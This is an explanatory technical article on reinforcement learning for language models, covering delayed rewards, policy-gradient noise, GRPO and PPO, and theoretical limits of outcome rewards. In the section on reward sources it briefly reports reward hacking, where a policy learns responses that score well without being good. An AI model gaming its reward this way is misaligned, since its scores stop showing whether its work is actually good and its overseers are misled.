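# Delayed rewards, large action spaces and consistent policy updates in reinforcement learning for language models

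## How a language model is trained by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. The model writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. The full sequence of tokens drawn for one prompt is called a response.

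Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling responses, scoring them, and making the better ones more likely. This is hard to do well because the score usually comes only at the end, each token has many possible choices, and the policy keeps changing while it learns.

### One training step

Each training step begins with a prompt from a training set, such as a maths question or a bug report with the code it concerns. The sampling software generates several responses, and a checking program or a second model gives each one a reward. The training software uses the rewards to compute advantages, which measure how much better a response, or a single token in it, turned out than the policy's average from the same point. It then adjusts the model's parameters, called weights, to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.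 Finally, it copies the new weights to the sampling software, which uses them to generate the next responses.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the settings of one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each update to its model R1-Zero used 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. The software generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them at random into 16 batches of 512 and made one update from each. By the last batch, the weights had changed 15 times since the model wrote the responses. The run lasted 10,400 updates, and accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Coding agents, which work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results, are trained on smaller batches of longer text. In *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026), a batch held 8 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and each attempt had a context of 131,072 tokens.

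Sampling and training usually run on separate software, with one engine built for fast generation and another for computing gradients, as Han and Hu (2026) describe in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. This is because a model has to generate a response one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it, but a single parallel pass can compute the probability of every token in a finished response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the processors that sample "actors" and those that train "learners".

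### Each token as an action, or the whole response as one

The usual formal description is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. For a prompt $x$ and tokens $y_0, y_1, \dots$, Han and Hu define

$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_{\le t}).$$

The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token, so the action space (the set of choices at each step) is by default the whole vocabulary. The transition appends the token to the state. The reward is zero at every step until the policy draws the special token that ends the response. The reward is then $R(x,y)$, the score of the finished text, which researchers call an outcome reward. The horizon is the number of decisions between the start and the reward.

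Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that appending a token is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. In robotics or games, researchers often discount later rewards by a factor below 1 for each step of delay, but for language models they nearly always set that factor to 1. According to the textbook, this is because the score applies to the completion as a whole, and discounting would reduce the weight of early tokens for no principled reason.

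In practice, developers cap the length of responses, so some never reach the ending token. Developers commonly give these a penalty instead of a score. Some set-ups also apply a small penalty at every token for drifting away from the starting model, so the intermediate rewards aren't exactly zero.

Training can also skip the intermediate states and treat the prompt as the only state and the entire response as a single action, which is rewarded immediately. A single-turn task then becomes what *SeeUPO* (2026) and others call a contextual bandit, a problem with one choice per situation and no later situations to consider. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approach is a better fit for training on human preferences, since only full responses earn a true reward. In its experiments, treating the full response as one action preserved performance and made training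 simpler, which is decent evidence for chat and summarisation. The paper also reports that a basic method, Vanilla Policy Gradient, beat Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the token-level standard of the time, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across its models and datasets. That margin doesn't show that single-action training is better, because Vanilla Policy Gradient, like PPO, still uses a critic, a learned model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response.

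For the basic gradient the two descriptions agree anyway. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Giving the whole response a weight is the same as giving that weight to each of its tokens. The choice starts to matter when a method assigns different credit to different tokens, which needs the token view, or when it learns from responses that some other policy sampled. For the second case, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the whole-response objective that developers actually want. The approximation holds while the two policies stay close.

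In an agent task, the model writes a turn, such as a terminal command, the environment returns output, and the model writes again. The full record of turns and returned output is called a trajectory. What the environment will return is uncertain, and part of its state may be hidden from the model. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, therefore treats the model's complete output in one turn as the action. Credit assignment, which means working out which decisions caused the reward, then has to identify both which turn mattered and which tokens within that turn mattered.

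### The policy gradient

Training needs the direction in which to move the weights, written $\theta$, so that the expected reward goes up. For one prompt the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

The sum runs over every possible response, and nobody can compute it. But the chain rule gives $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, and with that substitution

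$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(x,y) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big].$$

The last line, called the policy gradient, is an average over responses that the policy itself produces, so it can be estimated from a handful of samples. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the estimator that replaces the average with samples. For each sampled token, it finds the change in weights that makes the token more probable and scales that change by the reward of the whole response.

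The derivation never differentiates $R$, so a reward can be as simple as pass or fail from a test suite. In agent tasks, the probability of a trajectory also includes the probability of each output the environment returns. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that these factors don't depend on the weights, so their gradient is zero and they drop out.

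REINFORCE gives the right direction on average, with a lot of noise around it. The standard first remedy is a baseline, an expected reward $b$ that the software subtracts from the observed one. If $b$ does not depend on the response it is paired with, the subtraction leaves the average gradient alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

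The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so no update can make every response more likely at once. Adding a positive constant to every reward pushes up the probability of every sampled response, but over many samples these pushes cancel. Over a few samples they don't, which makes the update noisy.

If two responses to one prompt have rewards 3 and 1, plain REINFORCE pushes both up, the first three times as hard. If each response uses the other's reward as its baseline, the weights become +2 and −2, so REINFORCE pushes the worse response down. Using the mean of both rewards, which is 2, gives +1 and −1. The mean breaks the independence condition because it includes the response's own reward, but Han and Hu show that this only scales the update by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, here one half, which the learning rate absorbs. *On Reinforcement Learning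 and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) derives the constant baseline that minimises the noise, which is an average of rewards weighted by each sample's squared gradient. People use the plain mean instead because it takes almost no computation.

A baseline may also depend on the text so far. The natural candidate is $V(s_t)$, the average reward that the policy earns when it continues from state $s_t$. Write $Q(s_t,a_t)$ for the average reward after drawing token $a_t$ there and continuing as usual. The advantage is then

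$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

No one knows these averages exactly, so they have to be estimated. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind R1-Zero, compares each response with other responses to the same prompt, while PPO usually uses its critic.

Researchers often reduce noise by weighting each action only by the rewards that come after it, since an action can't influence the past. This classical method doesn't help here because the only reward comes at the end, so every token is still weighted by the full score.

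Supervised training has a similar objective. The model learns from text that someone else wrote, and training raises $\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is the expression inside REINFORCE with every weight set to 1. But a 500-token demonstration supplies 500 targets, one correct next token at each position, whereas a 500-token response in reinforcement learning supplies a single number that doesn't show which tokens were good. Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations, though. Developers only need a way to judge an answer, and the model may find solutions that no annotator would have written.

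### Where rewards come from

The older source is a model of human preferences. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick one, and developers train a reward model $r$ on many such pairs so that the probability of preferring $y_+$ to $y_-$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The annotators needn't be people. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had an earlier model judge each pair four times with the order shuffled, kept the pairs with a clear margin, and ended up with 66,000 of them. Some developers skip the reward model entirely and ask a language model to grade each response directly.

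The second source of reward is a program that checks the result. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a maths response earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Competition code had to pass hidden test cases, and fixes for bugs from real GitHub issues had to pass unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to verify. Agent training works much the same way. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the software applies the agent's finished patch to a fresh copy of the project and tests it there.

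Checkers cover fewer tasks than reward models but are harder to exploit. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, where a policy finds responses that score well without being good. Even for general chat, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage, because using them for longer risked the same problem.

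### From hundreds of tokens to hundreds of thousands

Zhang estimates that responses in the preference training of 2022 and 2023 were about 500 tokens long. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, use 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more on hard competition maths. Agent trajectories routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 or more turns. In one software-engineering set-up, they averaged about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns.

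Developers have also raised the limits on how much a model can generate. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's responses at 32,768 tokens, then doubled the cap after about 8,200 updates, and response length and accuracy both jumped at that point. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a coding agent can generate 65,536 tokens in a single turn, as many as R1-Zero could in an entire response, and up to 262,144 tokens can fit in a trajectory. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* limits training attempts to 65,536 tokens and 60 turns to save money, but allows 131,072 tokens and 150 turns in evaluation.

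The three obstacles arise at different points in the training step. Delay causes difficulty at scoring, because the software receives one number after the last token and has to spread it over the whole response. The resulting estimate tends to get noisier as the response gets longer. The large action space causes difficulty at sampling. Each token is drawn from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, so a batch of 512 responses covers almost none of the possible texts, and the reward carries no direct information about the tokens that the policy didn't draw. The changing policy causes difficulty when the software updates and copies the weights. The derivation of REINFORCE assumes that the responses come from the current policy, but in R1-Zero's schedule that was no longer true from the second of every sixteen updates onward. A fresh copy of the weights doesn't fully fix this, because the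 sampling and training engines can give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical, as Han and Hu point out.

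## How much a single final reward can teach

A pass/fail reward answers one yes-or-no question about a response that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Information theory measures such answers in bits, where one bit is what someone learns from a fair coin toss. A predictable result teaches less than a surprising one. If the policy passes a task with probability $p$, the average information in the reward is

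$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Pass rate | Bits per response | Bits per token at 10,000 tokens | Chance that 16 responses include both a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.0001 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.00005 | 81% |
| 3.5% | 0.22 | 0.00002 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1.6% |

The number of bits is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so each response provides as little information on a task that the model passes 99% of the time as on one that it fails 99% of the time. The last column matters for GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. If all 16 responses fail, every advantage is zero, and they contribute nothing to the update.

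*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that a policy-gradient update can get at most one bit of information about the reward function from a pass/fail result, however long the response or large the model. The REINFORCE update for one response is the gradient of the response's log-probability multiplied by its advantage. The gradient depends only on the policy and the sampled text, and the policy would have produced the same texts with the same frequencies whatever the reward function was, so all the update's information about the reward function comes from the advantage. A policy that never earns a reward gets zero bits. The limit applies to policy gradients, and a method that also trained the model to predict what its environment returns could learn much more from each attempt.

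Graded rewards raise the ceiling, since a score with eight levels can carry up to three bits.

### Measuring the pass rate before training

The least compute-intensive way to judge a task is to sample several responses per prompt from the starting model and compute each prompt's pass rate separately. The average over prompts can mislead, because if the model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, the average is a seemingly ideal 50% but the rewards carry no information. Small samples mislead too. At 95% confidence, sixteen failures in a row are compatible with a true pass rate as high as 17%, and it takes about 600 straight failures to put the rate below 0.5%.

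A model's chance of success before training can decide whether a run works. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a film quotation, rewarding only the exact string. A model that started with a 3.5% chance of producing it made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. These numbers don't establish a universal threshold, because the two models differ in more than their pass rates and a run with more samples per step would find rarer successes. But the researchers also changed the starting probability directly by fine-tuning models towards or away from the quotation. The models tuned towards it learned quickly, and those tuned away from it failed.

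Partial credit can remove the limit. Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. They conclude that, with a dense and correct reward, a model can learn behaviour it had almost no chance of producing at the start. Such a reward is easy to write when the target is a known string. For a competition maths problem, they had a language model award credit for five intermediate results, which was feasible because they had only one problem and knew its solution. Step-by-step reward models for whole training sets are much harder to get right.

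### One decisive choice among thousands

The bit count is an upper limit on what the model can learn from a response. The update also contains noise, which is easy to calculate in a small example.

Suppose a response consists of $T$ independent choices $a_t$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the first choice affects the reward, which is 1 if $a_1=1$ and 0 otherwise. Each choice has its own parameter $\theta_t$, with $\pi(a_t=1)=\sigma(\theta_t)$, so the derivative of its log-probability is $a_t-\tfrac12$. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is $a_1-\tfrac12$, so the derivative and the advantage are each either $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$.

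For the decisive choice the two signs always agree, and every sample contributes exactly $+\tfrac14$. For each of the other choices they agree half of the time, so a sample contributes $+\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$ at random. Averaging over $B$ samples leaves the decisive component at $\tfrac14$ and gives each of the other $T-1$ components a random error with variance $1/(16B)$. The true gradient is $\tfrac14$ in the first component and zero everywhere else. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the truth, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, is then

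$$\cos \approx \frac{1/4}{\sqrt{1/16+(T-1)/(16B)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(T-1)/B}}.$$

With 100 samples, the cosine between the update and the true gradient is 0.30 for 1,000 choices and 0.10 for 10,000. Without the baseline, the 0.30 would fall to about 0.22. For a small update of fixed length, the expected gain in reward is proportional to the cosine, so with 10,000 choices the update gains a tenth as much as a step along the true gradient would. Raising the cosine to 0.9 for 10,000 choices would take about 43,000 samples.

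Training still works because the noise also cancels from one update to the next. After 100 small updates of 100 samples each, the pushes on the decisive choice have added up and the others have mostly cancelled, so the total movement has a cosine of about 0.71. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning in general this way in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*: resampling lets the features that correlate with reward accumulate, while unrelated variation averages out.

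The exact figures don't apply to a real model, because its tokens share parameters. One weight affects thousands of tokens, so the updates from different tokens overlap instead of each having its own direction. Some of the noise then affects the weights that must change to make the decisive token more or less likely. Sharing can also help, because a habit such as checking the sign of an answer may earn reward on many prompts, and all of those prompts then move the same weights in the same direction. Real policies also give many tokens a probability close to 1, and these tokens add little noise because their gradients are close to zero. The general version of the formula replaces $T-1$ with the total variance of a single-sample gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient, a ratio that developers can estimate during a run.

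### Unbiased and noisy at once

The estimate in the example is unbiased, meaning that its average over many batches is the true gradient. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, show that this holds much more widely. Suppose every token really does earn some reward $r_t$ of its own, but nobody can observe these rewards and the software sees only their sum $R$. From the point of view of token $t$, the sum splits into two parts:

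$$R = \underbrace{(r_1+\dots+r_{t-1})}_{\text{fixed by the earlier text}} + \underbrace{(r_t+\dots+r_T)}_{\text{can depend on token } t}.$$

The rewards that come before token $t$ can't depend on it, so they act as a baseline and contribute zero to the average gradient. Weighting every token by the sum of all rewards therefore gives the same average gradient as weighting each token by the rewards that follow it. This means GRPO and similar methods can get the right gradient direction, on average, from a single score for the full response, without invented token rewards.

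"On average" hides the cost. The estimate with a cosine of 0.10 is also unbiased. He and colleagues derive a nearly optimal correction, which weights each token by the change it makes to the expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid y_{\le t}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid y_{<t}].$$

In the example this weight is $\pm\tfrac12$ for the decisive choice and zero for all the others, so the noise disappears and the cosine becomes 1. GRPO instead uses one baseline for the whole response, which amounts to using the expected score at the first token for every token. The authors conjecture that PPO has the smoother gradient for this reason, provided that its critic is good. Estimating those expectations requires either a critic or many continuations sampled from the middle of a response, and both take a lot of compute, so the paper's title is right about bias but too optimistic in other respects.

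### Ord's argument about long tasks

If one response yields at most one bit, longer responses provide less information per unit of computation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, quantifies this by comparing reinforcement learning with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text.

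A model can learn at most around 16 bits from one token of text, the information needed to pick that token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. As the model gets better at predicting, each token provides less new information, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. As a rough check, he divides the storage in GPT-4's weights, about $3\times10^{13}$ bits, by its roughly $10^{13}$ training tokens, and again gets 3. A pass/fail result provides at most 1 bit, so a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens to get one learns at most 0.0001 bits per token. For agents on tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, which lowers the information per token to about a millionth of the pre-training figure. By the same arithmetic, pre-training provides about 400,000 times as much information per token as the 131,000-token trajectories that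 coding agents already produce.

He cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that training may fall short of them in either stage. Scores for partial success would provide more information per attempt, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of such a score. The bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever is. He also points out that an attempt provides a full bit only when the pass rate is 50%. Developers who want an agent to be more than 99% reliable have to train it where each result is nearly certain, so the agent learns very little from each attempt.

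Ord predicts that the gains from reinforcement learning will be narrow. He doesn't conclude that the method fails, since its successes in maths and programming were already obvious when he wrote. Pre-training on a vast range of human writing improved thousands of skills that nobody was specifically targeting, whereas he expects reinforcement learning to produce deep ability in the trained areas and fewer unexpected improvements elsewhere.

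Some researchers reply that the relevance of the bits matters, not just their number. Pre-training supplies a great deal of information about which word comes next, but most of it has nothing to do with whether a proof is valid or a program runs. An outcome reward supplies little information, but all of it is about the result the developer wants. Pre-training has also already taught the model language, mathematics and programming, so going from occasional to regular success may take few bits. This would explain how a model can improve sharply within a few dozen updates, and why reinforcement learning would be a hopeless way to teach a language from scratch.

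The reply is convincing about why so little information can be enough. But if it means that the updates are all signal, it goes too far, because the reward doesn't identify the tokens that earned it, and at 10,000 choices most of the update was noise. The reply is also consistent with the prediction of narrow gains. If the few bits concern only the trained outcome, they don't directly push the model towards anything else.

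Evidence from 2026 only partly tests that prediction. Morris and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on hard maths problems. In their best run, which adjusted only about 100,000 parameters, the model's average over six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 54.6%, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 3.3% to 16.7%. The gains clearly extended beyond the training problems, but every test was still mathematics, and the researchers say their findings may not extend to science or creative writing. Released models can't show whether such gains transfer to other subjects either, because their developers rarely publish a full list of the tasks they trained on. If a model improves at chemistry, an outsider can't tell whether that came from training on mathematics or on chemistry.

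### Evidence from tiny adapters

If reinforcement learning really teaches a model only a small amount of information, a small change to the weights should be enough to hold it. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are thin, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row.

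Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, both with all its weights and with adapters of various sizes. Even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training. One of the runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each. At one bit per response, its rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters to store them in. By the same count, R1-Zero's run supplied at most 5.3 million bits. But in supervised training on large datasets, small adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

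The result fits the bit count well, but the test is loose because the adapter had far more capacity than it needed. Morris and colleagues ran a much tighter test. Their method, TinyLoRA, adjusts a model along fixed directions computed from its existing weights and trains only a few numbers that set how far to move. With 13 trained numbers (208 bits), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. With 120 numbers it reached 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of trained values. The run sampled about 90,000 responses, so the rewards could supply at most about 90,000 bits, which is still hundreds of times more than the 13 numbers could hold.

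The authors suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training may mostly have changed the style of the answers, for example by making them longer, so the result does not show that 208 bits taught the model to reason. Part of the jump from 76% on GSM8K may also come from the test setup, because the same untrained model scores 88.2% in the paper's comparison with another group's results. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

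Results from Qwen models need particular caution. Clay and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which random rewards raised these models' maths scores, even though such rewards carry zero bits about correctness. Their explanation is that random rewards most often reinforce the answers a model already gives most often. If the training set is all mathematics and those answers are usually right, accuracy goes up. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything, and a run with random rewards is a useful control. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its main comparison because Qwen's pre-training data was known to improve its maths, which makes that result the more reliable of the two.

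### When outcomes are enough in theory

The bit count suggests that scoring every step should teach far more than scoring only the end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under one condition the advantage is modest. They take a fixed set of $n$ trajectories with only a total reward for each, and fit a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the totals. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones. The error in judging a policy with them is at most on the order of

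$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the horizon, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The dependence on the horizon is polynomial, so long tasks need more data but not exponentially more.

The condition is in $C$, the coverage coefficient. It is the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of

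$$\frac{\text{probability that the new policy reaches the state and takes the action}}{\text{probability that the data-collecting policy does}}.$$

The data must already contain, reasonably often, every situation and action that the better policy would rely on. The proof works because different routes pass through the same state. Errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel out along one route, but not along all the routes that meet there.

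This fails for text because a language model's state is everything written so far, so exactly one route leads to each state. Jia and colleagues note that for token-level language models, coverage of states essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. The ratio is then a product over tokens. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 10% more likely than the old one did, the product is about $10^{41}$, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

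But the coefficient depends on which better policy is used for the comparison. One such policy is the starting policy restricted to responses that pass. It always succeeds, and it gives each remaining response $1/p$ times its old probability, so its coverage coefficient is exactly $1/p$. That is 2 at a 50% pass rate, 100 at 1%, and a million at one in a million. For pass/fail training, good coverage therefore means a pass rate that isn't tiny. Coverage is poor when the starting model almost never succeeds, or when the developer wants solutions unlike any that the model now writes.

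Those results concern a fixed dataset, while a training run keeps collecting new responses. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar polynomial bound for that case, again depending on coverage. They also show that a short horizon doesn't guarantee that outcomes are enough. In a two-step problem they construct, learning from outcomes takes a number of samples exponential in the dimension $d$ of the reward function, while learning from rewards at each step takes about $d^2$.

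Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that, when the goal is the sum of the step rewards and the data have good coverage, learning from outcomes alone requires on the order of $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is $T^3/\varepsilon^2$. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of $T$, even when there is nothing to learn about how the environment behaves.

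Their other result covers a case closer to a maths proof or a program, where one wrong step can ruin the whole attempt. If a trajectory earns its reward only when every step succeeds, learning can take on the order of $2^T$ trajectories, even with a coverage coefficient of at most 2 for individual states and actions. With 20 steps, their bound requires about 260,000 trajectories. Learning takes so many because a policy that guesses at each of 20 two-way steps succeeds about once in a million attempts, so nearly all the data are failures with the same reward. Real models do better because they get most steps right to begin with and can sometimes notice and repair a mistake.

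*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a pessimistic conclusion from a different model, in which each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, so the evidence about early steps fades exponentially. If 85% of the signal survives each step, 10,000 trajectories are enough to judge steps up to about 47 from the end. If 90% survives, the limit is 72. This limit grows only logarithmically with the number of trajectories. Sampling several continuations in parallel also has limited benefit, because if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them gives at most as much information as 10 independent ones. Emadi says that this setting lies outside the coverage condition of Jia and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict.

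How far this applies to a given task depends on whether later steps make earlier ones matter less. An agent that opens the wrong file can recover by opening the right one, and its first choice then has little effect on the outcome. But if nobody corrects a sign error in the second line of a derivation, the answer is still wrong 500 lines later. The difficulty in that case is the same as in the example of $T$ choices, where a signal of constant size is mixed with noise from all the other tokens.

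## Choosing between group comparison and a learned critic

Subtracting a good estimate of the expected reward removes part of that noise. GRPO's group average needs no extra model, but it is the same for every token in a response. PPO's critic can predict a different value at each token, so in principle its predictions can show where a response went wrong. But the critic is typically a second model as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and its predictions may be poor.

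### How GRPO scores a group

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around the mean.

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so the key step in a correct response and the pointless detour before it both get +1.73.

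Some developers instead use a leave-one-out baseline, the average reward of the other responses in the group. As in the earlier example with two responses, this only multiplies the mean-centred advantages by a constant, here 8/7, which a change in the learning rate can offset. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt.

### What the division changes

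Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the effect exactly for pass/fail rewards. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, one prompt contributes

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ is the same average over the wrong ones. Without the division, the factor in front is $\sigma^2$. A group of eight with four correct responses then has a factor of 0.25, and a group with only one has 0.11, or 44% as much. With the division the factors are 0.50 and 0.33, so the lopsided group has 66% as much influence as the even one.

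*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and drops the division in a variant called Dr. GRPO. For large groups, the division makes training maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ for each prompt instead of the pass rate $p$. A gain of one percentage point on a prompt with a 5% pass rate then counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain at 50%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded pass rates. Very easy and very hard problems contributed 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it.

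This isn't necessarily a defect. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved the hardest prompts while the version without the division stalled on them. Developers have a reason to keep the division if they care most about hard problems, and to drop it if they want the highest average pass rate.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is riskier with graded rewards. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, point out that a group of up to 16 pass/fail rewards containing both passes and failures has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, which limits how much the division can magnify differences between rewards. Graded scores have no such minimum. By the end of training on one of their simulated control tasks, a group at the 95th percentile had a standard deviation 657 times as large as one at the 5th percentile. Dividing gives both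 groups the same weight, although the rewards in the second group hardly differ.

GRPO's original objective also averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. A token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalized only a tenth as much as one in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this may partly explain why responses grow longer during training. Many developers now give every token in the batch equal weight.

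### Groups with nothing to compare

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. With pass/fail rewards, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the pass rate and $G$ is the group size. At a 1% pass rate, 92% of groups of eight contain no success. Uniform groups are also common at ordinary difficulty levels. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math would be uniform. This share can also rise during training, as the model learns to solve more prompts on every attempt.

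In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discard these uniform groups and keep sampling prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition maths, starting from plain GRPO and adding one change at a time. Discarding uniform groups was the last change and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any step. The size of that gain may depend on the order of the changes.

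The extra sampling hardly affected total training time, because the system already waited for the longest response in each round and the fuller batches reduced the number of updates it needed. Harder prompts would require much more sampling. At a 1% pass rate, it takes about 13 groups of eight, or 104 responses, to get one usable group.

Discarding groups also distorts the advantages in those that remain. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) proves that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit in the remaining groups, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this. At a 1% pass rate, a surviving group of eight usually has one success. Subtracting the group mean gives that success an advantage of 0.875 instead of the true 0.99, and gives each failure −0.125 instead of −0.01.

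These errors are less harmful than they look, because failures in the discarded groups have the opposite error: they got 0 instead of −0.01. If the software only subtracts the mean, the errors cancel over all groups, apart from the usual factor of 7/8. The average update still has the right direction as long as the software replaces a discarded group with one for a newly drawn prompt. If it retries the same prompt until the group is mixed, hard prompts get far more weight than they otherwise would. Yang and colleagues propose giving extra weight to hard prompts and report better scores on five maths benchmarks, but this gain may come from the emphasis on hard prompts rather than from correcting an error.

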